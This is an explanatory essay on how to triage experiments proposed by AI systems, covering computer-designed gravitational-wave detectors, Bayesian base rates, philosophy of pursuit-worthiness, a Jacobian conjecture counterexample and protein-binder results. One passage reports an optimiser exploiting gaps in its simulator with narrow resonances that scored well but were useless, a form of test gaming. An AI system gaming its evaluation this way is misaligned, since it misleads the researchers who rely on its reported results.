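# How to triage experiments proposed by AI when experts cannot judge them

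## What it means for an experiment to lie outside expert judgement

In most fields, artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose more scientific experiments than anyone can run. Triage means sorting these proposals into ones to run now, ones to test cheaply first, ones to hold and ones to refuse. Scientists and funders have long sorted proposals by asking experts what is likely to work. This method is less reliable when experts understand a proposal and expect it to fail, since they may be wrong, and less reliable still when they have no sound basis for expecting anything. Physicists met both problems when they used software to design detectors for gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime from violent events such as black hole mergers.

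### Detectors that no physicist would have drawn

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected a gravitational wave in 2015, is an interferometer. A laser beam splits in two, travels up and down two four-kilometre arms at right angles, and recombines, so a tiny change in one arm's length relative to the other alters the light at the output. Caltech Experimental Gravity, one of the groups behind the new designs, estimates on its project page *Generative Optical Design* that people have explored about ten fundamentally different layouts in sixty years.

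*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) searches the rest of the possible detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beamsplitters can combine in more than 100 million ways, each with its own continuous settings, so trying layouts one by one is impractical. The paper instead defines a single very general instrument, a grid of cells that each contain a beamsplitter enclosed by four mirrors. A mirror set to full transmission is effectively absent, so changing the settings (reflectivities, distances, laser powers, mirror masses) can turn one layout into another. A computer can therefore search for layouts by tuning numbers, which computers do well. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 such settings and a five-by-five grid 463.

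Urania, the program that does the tuning, starts with a pool of thousands of designs, many of them random. It runs 1,000 optimisations in parallel, each adjusting one design's settings to improve its simulated sensitivity, and returns any improved version to the pool. It picks better designs more often as starting points, and adds a little noise to help the search out of dead ends. A second process removes parts that make no difference. In total, this took about 1.5 million processor-hours. Fifty designs beat LIGO Voyager, a next-generation design by humans. The physicists had first optimised Voyager's own fifty-odd parameters for each target, so a win had to come from a better layout and not just better settings.

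The raw designs were a mess, and Rana Adhikari, who had led LIGO's detector optimisation team in the mid-2000s, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that they looked like "alien things". Even after the team had cleaned them up, he said, he would have told a student who brought him one, "No, no, that's ridiculous". It took months to understand what was going on. One design sends the light through an extra three-kilometre ring before it reaches the detector. The light's pressure on the mirrors leaves a pattern in the quantum noise, and the ring lets the readout use that pattern to reduce the noise at low frequencies. Russian physicists had worked out the principle decades earlier, but nobody had pursued it experimentally.

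Krenn and colleagues report sensitivity three to five times better than Voyager's in the target frequency bands, counting quantum noise and fluctuations in the laser's frequency and intensity, but not thermal noise. The volume of space a detector can survey grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so an average 4.1-fold gain in the band for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers would mean nearly 69 times as many expected events. Adhikari's own estimate in Quanta Magazine is much smaller. He said LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive all along if the ideas had been available when it was being built. These figures have different baselines, and the larger ones are not forecasts for LIGO.

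All of these designs come from a simulator called Finesse. None of the detectors has been built, and many problems remain open, including how to control the mirrors, how much light the optics would lose, and how much thermal noise from the mirror coatings would blur the signal. That noise was "unacceptably high" in the designs with short cavities and ten-gram mirrors, so the team re-optimised with longer cavities. When the simulator checked too few frequencies, Urania returned designs with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies, which scored very well on the test but were useless at other frequencies. Checking 100 frequencies fixed this, but a search this intensive will find whatever gap the simulator leaves, and a physicist who does not understand a design will struggle to notice it. The newer *ADAPT for Science* (2026), a system in which several AI agents search for better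 designs, also scores each candidate interferometer by simulation at 100 frequencies.

### Ideas have become cheap and laboratory tests have not

LIGO took more than twenty years from the start of construction to its first detection. Few experiments are that slow, but ideas are often much easier to produce than to test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists who use AI save nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research. The bottleneck then moves to physical experiments and validation. In the report's survey of 637 scientists, about 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).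 The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent heavy users of AI, and nobody measured the backlogs directly.

Checking AI output takes time even before laboratory work begins. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Robots can run only some of the experiments that follow. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate are mostly "some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

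The need for triage varies by field. In mathematics and program search, as Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a computer can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, often as soon as it appears. Researchers can therefore generate a great many candidates and check them all, which leaves little to triage. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and even a finished test leaves a scientist with a probability rather than a definite answer.

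### Prior, base rate and likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for this situation. It starts from a prior, the probability that a hypothesis is true before the test in question. It then takes in the evidence through a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the rule reads

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

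and it is easier to use with odds: the odds after the test equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, an AI system proposes 1,000 compounds as drugs for a disease, and 2% of the compounds in earlier batches of this kind worked. That 2% is the base rate, the share of proposals of a given kind that succeed, and it is a reasonable prior for any single compound. A cheap cell-culture test is positive for 80% of compounds that work and 5% of those that don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. About 20 of the 1,000 compounds work, and 16 of those test positive, as do 49 of the 980 that don't work. A compound that tests positive therefore has a 16 in 65 chance of working, or about 25%. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49 by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer, odds of 16 to 49. A compound that tests negative has about a 0.4% chance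 of working.

The cheap test cut 1,000 candidates to 65 while losing only four real drugs, but the meaning of a positive result depends on the base rate. A candidate that tests positive has a 64% chance of success if the base rate is 10%, but only a 1.6% chance if it is 0.1%. An expert who can't say which base rate is right can't say much about what a positive result means.

A base rate also needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it, and for strange proposals, choosing that class is most of the difficulty. There are far too few kilometre-scale interferometers with new layouts to give a base rate for a Urania detector. Physics experiments designed by computer are a larger class, and *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) notes that laboratories have carried out many that Krenn's programs designed. It does not give the number that failed, though,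 and a tabletop arrangement of crystals is a poor guide to a four-kilometre detector.

### Counterintuitive proposals, opaque proposals, and some that are neither

A counterintuitive proposal is one that experts understand but give a low prior probability of working. An expert who says "that will never work" is stating such a prior. Krenn's group encountered one of these proposals in 2021, when a student, Soren Arlt, used their design software to find a good way of entangling two photons that had never interacted (entangled particles share a single quantum state even when far apart). Anton Zeilinger's group had proposed a method for this in the early 1990s, and the software's arrangement looked nothing like it. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. The group then concluded from a separate mathematical analysis that the design would work, and in December 2024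 Xiao-Song Ma's team at Nanjing University built it and confirmed that it did. This is a small example of triage, in which a proposal with a low prior passed an inexpensive check on paper before anyone ran the expensive experiment. One success doesn't show how often such designs work, and magazines rarely cover the ones that fail as expected.

An opaque proposal gives experts no sound basis for any estimate. Many of the tricks in the fifty published detector designs are still "completely alien" to the people who found them, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. A physicist looking at one of these designs doesn't expect it to fail, and simulation results support its predicted quantum noise. But whether a real version would survive stray heat, misalignment and lost light depends on which physical effects the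 design relies on, and the physicist doesn't know what those are. An honest expert would therefore decline to give a probability, although a less careful one would make up a number.

The distinction matters in practice because a low prior usually rests on an argument, which colleagues can check for a weak step. With an opaque proposal, they have only the proposal itself and whatever the simulator or the AI system reports about it. Experts can still work to understand the proposal, and they often succeed. Krenn and Champion write that it usually takes weeks to understand the physics of a computer-designed experiment, but that a later version of their software, built around simplified graphs, produces solutions that physicists can generally understand at once. The detector with the extra ring was opaque for months and then turned out to be closely related to a known scheme. A proposal is therefore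 opaque to particular people at a particular time, and having a good physicist study it for a few weeks may be the cheapest test available.

*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) makes a related distinction between AI as a "cultural alien", unfamiliar but understandable to human scientists, and as a "cognitive alien", whose predictions no human scientist could understand or represent. Anything from a cognitive alien would be opaque. But even when experts can follow every step of a proposal, they can have no basis for an estimate if nobody has ever measured anything like it.

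Many proposals look strange without being counterintuitive or opaque. Some are just new, and experts can still judge them. For example, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one medical literature linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulatory complaint, to thick blood, while another reported that fish oil thins blood. No one had connected the two findings before. Once he did, any physician could see why fish oil might help, and later experiments supported the idea.

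Other proposals are badly explained. For example, a proposal might be to "integrate multi-omics data" (measurements of genes, proteins and other molecules together) to predict a disease better, without saying what currently limits the prediction. This gives an expert nothing to estimate. The fault is in the write-up, though the experiment itself may seem opaque, and the remedy is to send the proposal back and ask what the limit is.

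Finally, a proposal may be incoherent, meaning that its parts don't fit together into anything testable. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced likely examples by drawing three machine-learning concepts at random and having a language model write each triple up as a research idea. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees failed to spot the problem. They gave the random ideas an average quality of 3.75, slightly above the 3.68 for ideas that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had composed from the same list of concepts. When an automated pipeline then ran small experiments on the ideas, the reports based on the random triples ranked last by a wide margin. The evidence is thin, because there were only ten ideas per method and the judge of the reports was another language model. It does suggest that fluent prose can hide an idea's incoherence from human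 readers, and that small experiments can reveal problems that reading misses.

### Most AI proposals are conventional

Evidence on ordinary language models suggests that AI systems do not flood science with alien ideas, despite the example of the detectors. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers from three machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that probably inspired it, gave the titles and abstracts of those to nine language models, and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then labelled every idea, human or machine, by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it proposed.

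The models proposed combining existing work much more often than people did. Depending on the model, between 47.1% and 64.2% of their ideas started from the claim that two literatures or methods were disconnected and needed a bridge, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Explicit synthesis was the method in 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas and 5.1% of human ones. For two models examined more closely, the main verb of a one-sentence summary was "integrate" for 34% of their ideas and 2% of the human ones, while people were far more likely to "replace" a component that wasn't working. Giving models fuller summaries of the earlier papers didn't reduce this tendency, and letting them reason at length before answering increased it. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, the share of bridging ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% with longer reasoning.

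Three things weaken this finding somewhat. The human ideas had survived their authors' reconsideration and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Asking for gaps across a stack of papers also tends to encourage bridging, although Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other prompts. And newer models have since replaced several of the nine tested. But Artiles and colleagues found something similar with a different method. In 300 separate calls, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 for novel combinations from a list of 273 concepts, and got the equivalent of about 57 distinct ideas by their measure of diversity. When ten of Claude's ideas went through the automated pipeline, the number about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) rose from two to eight.

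Most experiments proposed by AI are conventional, which generally makes triage easier. Experts can compare a conventional proposal with many similar experiments and estimate a base rate, so their difficulty is mainly the number of proposals. The proposals they cannot judge come disproportionately from systems built to search for ideas outside expert judgement.

### Searching where researchers do not look

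Urania gets outside human habits because it optimises physics and never consults the literature. A second approach uses the literature as a map of where researchers already are and steers away from them. Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, called the results "alien" hypotheses. (Anthropic has used the phrase "alien science" less cheerfully, as a warning about research that people can no longer check.)

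Sourati and Evans's *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) links materials, their properties and the scientists who have published on them into one network. A program takes random walks through the network, moving from a property to a paper that mentions it, then to an author or material in that paper, and so on. Where many walks connect a material to a property, some scientist is likely to think of the connection soon. The method predicted well what scientists would study. In 2020, between 36% and 38% of the treatments it picked for COVID-19 entered clinical trials within a year, against 10% for a method that used only the text of papers. Entering a trial counted as a hit whether or not the drug worked.

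Sourati and Evans then reversed the idea and looked for pairs that seemed plausible from the text of the literature but lay far apart in the network of people. As they gave distance more weight relative to plausibility, scientists took longer to reach the selected hypotheses, or never reached them in the years studied. To judge the unreached hypotheses, Sourati and Evans scored them with theory, such as quantum-mechanical calculations for materials that turn heat into electricity, or closeness in networks of interacting proteins for drugs. As the weight on distance rose, these scores held up after scientists' interest had fallen away, and the best balance was a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 on distance. The study did not involve synthesising the materials or giving the drugs to patients.

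Artiles and colleagues applied the scheme to research on language models, where walks through the network were no longer informative because machine-learning researchers publish on almost everything. They used a language model to break 16,068 papers into short statements of method, then grouped these into 273 "idea atoms", recurring building blocks larger than a keyword and smaller than a paper. The average paper contains 3.38 atoms. They treated every possible triple of atoms, about 3.35 million in all, as a candidate research direction and gave each two scores.

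The coherence score measures how readily the atoms would turn up in one paper. A small neural network learns to predict each atom in a paper from the ones before it, and for a set S of n atoms the score is the average log-probability:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

The availability score measures how close the set lies to the past work of existing authors. Another pair of networks learns which atoms tend to belong to the same researcher's output, and compares the candidate with 39,791 authors. The score A(S) is the median similarity among the closest few, so that one generalist who has worked on everything cannot make an idea count as available. Unavailability U(S) is simply −A(S). After putting both scores on a common scale (written z), the method ranks candidates by

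$$F_\beta(S) = (1-\beta)\,z_C(S) + \beta\,z_U(S)$$

With β at 0 the ranking rewards only coherence, and with β at 1 only distance from what researchers already do.

To test the method, they rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which left 191 atoms and 1,143,135 triples, and checked whether the 10,000 top-ranked triples appeared in 2025 papers. Those papers contained 2,424 distinct triples. Ranking by coherence alone included 762 of them, or 35.9 times chance, since a random list of the same length would have included about 21. This strong forecasting result mostly reflects researchers continuing their existing work, because 733 of the 762 were combinations that had already appeared together in an earlier paper. Of the 1,411 strictly novel triples, whose atoms had never shared a paper, coherence alone included 29, or 2.35 times chance. Setting β to 0.4 raised that to 40, or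 3.24 times chance, but reduced the overall total from 762 to 453. With β at 0.9, the list included none of the 2025 triples.

The sampler finds new combinations that researchers later choose to publish at about three times the rate expected by chance, but only 40 of the 10,000 combinations on its list were hits. One year is also a short time in which to confirm ideas selected because people would be slow to think of them. Two of the paper's authors co-founded Tiptree, a company that develops research-discovery tools.

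### Why a coherence score is no evidence of truth

The networks that score coherence learned from papers' descriptions of methods. Artiles and colleagues deliberately left out experimental results, reasoning that results depend on their setting and can't be recombined. A technique that worked therefore gets the same score as one that failed if papers describe both alongside the same other methods. The 2025 test doesn't fix this, since a hit there means only that somebody published the combination, and publication is weak evidence of truth. Duede and Evans cite efforts to reproduce preclinical biomedical papers that succeeded only 10 to 25% of the time, and argue that scientists who share methods and assumptions tend to confirm one another's findings because they share them.

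A low score is also weak evidence against a proposal. The method can only recombine atoms already in the literature, and it gives lower scores to combinations that don't resemble existing papers, even though a real break with the field probably wouldn't resemble them. Low availability is just as ambiguous, because a gap in the literature may mean that nobody thought to try the idea, or that several groups tried it, failed, and published nothing.

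By Bayes' rule, a high coherence score should raise the probability of a hypothesis only if true hypotheses get high scores more often than false ones do. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often, and no one has measured it. The automated pipeline came closest, but its judge compared the quality of the reports and did not record whether the ideas worked. Sourati and Evans had better evidence in one respect, because quantum-mechanical calculations at least bear on whether a material has the property in question. A laboratory can use a coherence score to decide which strange proposals are well-formed enough to read, but it still needs a prior from somewhere else.

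## Why an unlikely hypothesis can still be worth testing

In 1980, most doctors believed, with good reason, that excess acid, often due to stress, caused peptic ulcers. Treatments based on the acid theory worked reasonably well, and a landmark 1954 study had suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Around 1980, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to investigate the theory that bacteria cause many ulcers, work that later won them a Nobel Prize. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher 2022) argues that it was rational for them to start, even though the evidence then favoured the acid theory. That evidence could guide what doctors believed, but it did not settle what a researcher should work on.

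Accepting a hypothesis means believing it, or at least treating it as true when prescribing a drug or designing an instrument. Pursuing it means spending time and money on testing or developing it. A hypothesis can be worth that effort even if it is unlikely to be true. Marshall and Warren were chosen as an example because they succeeded, so their story doesn't show how often pursuing an unlikely hypothesis succeeds.

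The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that someone who wants true beliefs should work on the best-supported theory, because work on a false one tends to produce more false beliefs. On this view, pursuing a weak theory makes sense only when colleagues are already working on the strong one. Rune Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis at Durham University, replies that a reliable test of a false hypothesis will probably show that it is false, which is itself a truth. Nyrup grants that Kitcher has a better case against using a poorly supported theory to solve other problems. Testing an AI system's strange idea therefore poses little risk to a laboratory's other beliefs, but the laboratory should be slower to base further experiments on that idea.

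### Peirce's economy of research

The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce treated choosing what to research as an economic problem. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes his 1879 "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" as an economic model of project selection, and possibly the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Peirce asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a fixed amount of money, time and energy. His measure was the value of the next small gain in precision divided by its cost. This ratio tends to fall as work on a question continues, and in a later passage, *Economy of Research*, Peirce concluded that beyond a certain point more precision is not worth pursuing.

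He later applied the same thinking to hypotheses. If a scientist can test one hypothesis in two or three days and another in a month, he advised in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), the quick test should come first, "even if its apparent likelihood is a good deal less". Suppose two rival hypotheses cannot both be true, the tests are conclusive, and the scientist stops on finding the true one. One hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true and takes 3 days to test, while the other has a 30% chance and takes 30 days. Starting with the quick test takes 3 + 0.95 × 30 = 31.5 days on average, and starting with the slow one takes 30 + 0.70 × 3 = 32.1 days. The quick test should go first whenever its hypothesis has the higher probability divided by days of testing. Here, that would be true even if the hypothesis were almost ten times less likely than its rival.

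Peirce went further in a passage that Nyrup quotes, writing that sometimes "the very fact that a hypothesis is improbable recommends it". He meant hypotheses that a scientist can quickly refute if they are false. Elsewhere he gave the example of scholars deciphering cuneiform, who took up one or two hypotheses that nobody considered likely, soon refuted them, and were much better off for it.

Peirce also thought that most probabilities of untested hypotheses were subjective and worth little. He made an exception for extreme cases backed by solid evidence. He would have told a man who claimed he could turn lead into gold, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold." Even then, he insisted, the improbability mattered only because it made the test a bad use of time.

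### What makes a hypothesis worth pursuing

Larry Laudan gave the distinction its modern form in 1977, as Fischer (2025) recounts in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*. Laudan was answering a puzzle from Paul Feyerabend. A new theory has nearly always been tested less than its established rival, so if scientists worked only on theories they had good reason to accept, no new theory would ever catch up. Laudan proposed judging theories separately in a "context of acceptance" and a "context of pursuit". In the context of pursuit, he held, it is always rational to work on the research tradition that is solving problems fastest, even if a rival has solved more in total.

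Other philosophers soon criticized that criterion, including von Eckardt (1990) in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Fischer objects that Laudan did not explain how to measure the rate of progress or how to weigh one problem against another. The criterion is even less help with a new proposal from an AI system, which has no record of solving problems.

There are several rival accounts of what makes a hypothesis worth pursuing. Fleisher looks for features such as testability, a useful analogy with something better understood, and a tendency to suggest new experiments. DiMarco and Khalifa, in *Sins of inquiry* (2022), judge a pursuit by norms for asking and answering questions, so a critic has to point to a norm the researchers have broken. Duerr and Fischer, in *Rationally warranted promise* (2025), want competent evaluators to weigh a theory's prospects of gaining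 virtues such as explanatory power and coherence. Dunja Šešelja and two colleagues, whom Nyrup follows, add that the answer depends on who is deciding. Researchers in a field may want someone to test a hypothesis even though no particular laboratory should drop its own work to do so. A funder and a laboratory head can therefore both be right when they reach different decisions about the same AI proposal.

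All of these accounts allow for pursuing a hypothesis that is probably false. Fischer's own starting point is to weigh what an experiment could teach, how likely it is to do so, and how much effort it would take. This is closest to Peirce's account and the easiest to express as a calculation.

### The argument in three steps

1. A test is worth running when the probability that the hypothesis is true, multiplied by the payoff if it is, exceeds the cost of the test.
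2. A low probability does not settle how large the payoff is or how much the test costs.
3. So improbability alone is no ground for refusing to run a test.

With p for the probability, V for the payoff and c for the cost, the rule in step 1 is

$$pV > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{V}$$

The second form gives a break-even probability, below which the test is not worth its cost.

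Suppose one hypothesis has a 2% chance of a payoff of 100, another has a 50% chance of a payoff of 3, and each costs 1 to test. The expected net return is 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1 for the first and 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 for the second. A panel that ranked them by plausibility would choose the second and get half the expected return.

A small overestimate can erase the long shot's advantage, though. The long shot breaks even at a probability of 1%, so if an expert says 2% and the truth is 1%, the expected gain is zero. People are not good at telling 2% from 1%. The safer bet breaks even at 33%, which leaves room for a much larger error. Even if the 2% estimate is right, a laboratory that tests ten independent long shots of this kind has an 82% chance of finding nothing, and one that tests a hundred has a 13% chance. Nyrup warns that such formulas look more precise than the rough estimates that go into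 them, and uses them mainly to make the reasoning clear.

Step 2 is hard to dispute, because we can't infer the price of the reagents from how improbable a claim is. Most of the argument's problems are in step 1.

### Payoffs that anyone can inflate

The rule multiplies by a payoff, and anyone can claim a large one. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with far more than it contains. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes the expected gain larger than the loss of the wallet. A reviewer who takes the payoff from the proposal is in the same position as Pascal. If an AI system writes the proposals, the ones that promise to end ageing will rank first, even without any intent to deceive.

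One reply is that the probability should fall as the promised payoff grows. A compound that cures every cancer is much less likely to exist than one that shrinks a single kind of tumour. This helps, but the rule works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the payoff rises, and nothing guarantees that.

It is safer to limit the payoff. Someone other than the proposer can estimate it from what comparable results have been worth, and real payoffs usually have a ceiling. Even Peirce's visitor could have made only so much money by turning lead into gold, because the price of gold would have dropped as he sold more. Reviewers can also decline to act on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate. No expert can reliably tell one in a million from one in a billion, yet the difference changes the expected value a thousandfold. Such a cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and will occasionally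 exclude a real discovery. It also qualifies the conclusion in step 3, because extreme improbability becomes a reason to refuse any test that isn't nearly free.

Payoffs can also be negative. Nyrup retells an example from the philosopher Philip Quinn about a hunter who kills her target only half the time. A tiger skin is worth more than a rabbit skin, but a wounded tiger is very dangerous, so she should hunt rabbits, and being honest with herself about the risk doesn't change that.

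### More improbable ideas than anyone could test

The particle physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that he received about fifty preprints in the mail every week, and that he could not have given them all a fair hearing even if he had dropped everything else. Peirce had described the same difficulty in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901). He wrote that disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives, and that in physics the number of possible hypotheses is sometimes infinite. If every improbable idea with a large payoff deserved a test, scientists would never finish testing them, and AI systems can now supply such ideas even faster.

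This argument does not mean that a laboratory has to test every unlikely hypothesis. A low chance of success is not enough reason to refuse a proposal, but a better use for the same money is. Before running a test, a laboratory should consider what it would have to give up, which can be a lot when many proposals are waiting.

Peirce answered that scientists have to trust the human mind to guess well enough to reach the right hypothesis before trying very many. He found evidence of this instinct in two subjects, mechanics (including geometry) and how people and some animals think and feel. He therefore advised starting with whichever hypothesis seems simplest to the human mind, and added that simple hypotheses are the easiest to eliminate when they are wrong.

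This answer works poorly for the stranger AI proposals. The interferometers that Urania designed did not come from human guesses, and nobody found them simple. To keep Peirce's answer, we would have to trust the machine's guesses instead, and we would need evidence for that trust from how its earlier proposals turned out.

### Deciding without an agreed probability

Experts can't give a value of p for an opaque proposal, but they only need to judge whether p is above the break-even point. If a test costs 1 and success would be worth 1,000, the break-even probability is 0.1%. Experts who can't say whether the chance is 1% or 40% can still agree to run the test. If the test costs 100, the break-even point is 10%, which falls within their range, so they can't use the rule to decide. The rule also doesn't help when an expert says, quite reasonably, that the chance might be anything down to zero.

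Alan Musgrave suggested comparing the best and worst outcomes when nobody can assign a probability. His example, which Nyrup discusses, is the eighteenth-century contest between Lavoisier's chemistry and the older phlogiston theory. Lavoisier's theory predicted that chemists could extract oxygen from every acid. Even if this prediction failed, as it did, the failure would be an interesting discovery, whereas the phlogiston theory offered at best uninteresting fixes for known anomalies. Nyrup points out that Musgrave's method still requires some knowledge of what might happen. If the future of both theories were completely unpredictable, they would have the same best and worst cases.

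When experts cannot make sense of a proposal, they may not know which failures would be interesting. It then makes more sense to fund a few weeks of study or a small pilot than to argue about how likely the hypothesis is.

### What a failed test is worth

Step 1 also leaves something out, because it gives no credit for learning that a hypothesis is false. If that knowledge is worth W, the rule becomes

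$$pV + (1-p)W > c$$

In the earlier example, if ruling out the long shot were worth just 0.5, its average value after costs would rise from 1 to 1.49. Nyrup's full model is more detailed. A researcher may end up accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it or suspending judgement, and it may be true or false, which makes six outcomes. Misleading results count against the test. (How much an imperfect test can teach is a subject in itself.)

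In the longer formula, the value of a test rises as the hypothesis becomes less probable (as p falls), provided that a refutation would be worth more than a confirmation. Karl Popper's preference for improbable theories is a special case. He held that evidence can refute a theory but never establish it, so for him the first term is zero and only (1 − p)W is left.

Physicists sometimes design experiments so that both terms are large, which Fischer calls a "no-lose situation". Before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson, there was no overwhelming consensus that it would. But physicists broadly agreed that ruling the particle out would also advance the field, and some thought that would be the more interesting result.

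Few failures are worth that much. Refuting the Higgs would have been important because so much physics relied on it, but hardly anything relies on the typical improbable idea from an AI system. If nobody believed the idea or would have acted on it, W is close to zero. If a proposer defends a weak experiment by saying that we always learn something, they should have to say what we would learn and who would act differently as a result.

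Even a very implausible hypothesis can be worth testing if the test has enough other merits, as the case of the "fifth force" shows. In the late 1980s, physicists extensively tested a proposal for an extra force with about 1% of the strength of gravity and a range of around a hundred metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded it as conclusively refuted, but some of them continued the experiments. The historian and philosopher Allan Franklin, whose account Nyrup uses, explains that the apparatus was already running, so more measurements cost relatively little. The new measurements could also help the physicists find sources of error and test for other small departures from Newton's law of gravity.

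### When checking costs almost nothing

In July 2026, mathematicians got an extreme example of a test that takes little effort. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, so another polynomial map can always undo it.

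Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X, in a post whose casual tone gave Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* its title. He had found it with the AI model Claude Fable. In the version that Terence Tao gives in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the map sends (x, y, z) to the three values

$$(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$
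$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$
$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check this by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The map's polynomials have degree up to seven, so its determinant could have degree 18 and more than 1,300 non-constant coefficients, all of which must be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients between them. Tao points to this kind of mismatch and concludes that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map. But the people checking it didn't need to know how Fable had found it, or have an opinion on whether an AI system could settle such a problem. The test took almost no effort, so the break-even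 probability was close to zero. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that computer-checked verifications appeared on the day of the announcement. The geometric explanation came afterwards, and Tao still has no completely satisfactory explanation for a key step.

The check was quick partly because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal statement, whereas a proof that the conjecture was true could have been very long. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. If Fable's map had failed, mathematicians would have learned almost nothing about the conjecture, but that hardly matters when a check takes minutes.

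A drug for a slow disease is different. Suppose a trial has to follow patients for five years and costs $50 million, and a working drug would be worth $500 million. If a failed trial teaches nothing of value, the break-even probability is 10%. A pharmacologist who puts the chance at 3% should refuse and one who puts it at 20% should go ahead, but neither will find out who was right until the money is spent. Particle colliders are slower still. Fischer notes that choosing one can shape a field's research for several decades, which is why physicists argue about the choice in such detail beforehand. When a test is this expensive, it matters a great deal which estimate is better, and the obvious place to check is the record of similar proposals.

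## How often counterintuitive proposals succeed

To estimate a base rate from similar proposals, someone must first decide which proposals count as similar. For a strange idea from an AI system, the class could be everything AI systems have proposed, every surprising proposal from anyone, all the work in that field, or the earlier output of that one system. The idea belongs to all of these classes, and their success rates can differ severalfold. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Cases in a narrower class resemble the new one more closely, but there are fewer of them, so someone still has to judge whether there are enough to give a reliable rate.

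### One experiment with many success rates

In protein design, the rates can be far apart. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a target protein, and many medicines work by binding to a target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which its AI model Claude designed binders against 15 targets. Claude ran specialist design programs already used in the field, with almost no human help, and two outside companies made and tested the proteins.

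Of Claude's 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. The rate ranged from 22.6% to 35.1% depending on the model and the set-up, compared with a typical 10 to 15% for the field. Claude produced at least one design that bound for 14 of the 15 targets, and for at least six targets it produced one that bound tightly enough to be a plausible start for a drug. Success rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Against RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, one set-up had a 40% success rate, compared with 3.7% for entrants in an open competition. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to grip, had confirmed binding.

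A chemist deciding whether to order one more design against maltose-binding protein should look mainly at the 0 out of 90. The 14 out of 15 is more relevant to a company starting on a new target, though the company should probably discount it because most of the targets were standard benchmarks that many groups had already studied. Anthropic also began with 16 targets and dropped one because the protein clumped and made the measurements inconclusive. Counting that target as a failure would lower the record only slightly, to 14 out of 16, but excluding one case could change the result a lot in a study of three or four.

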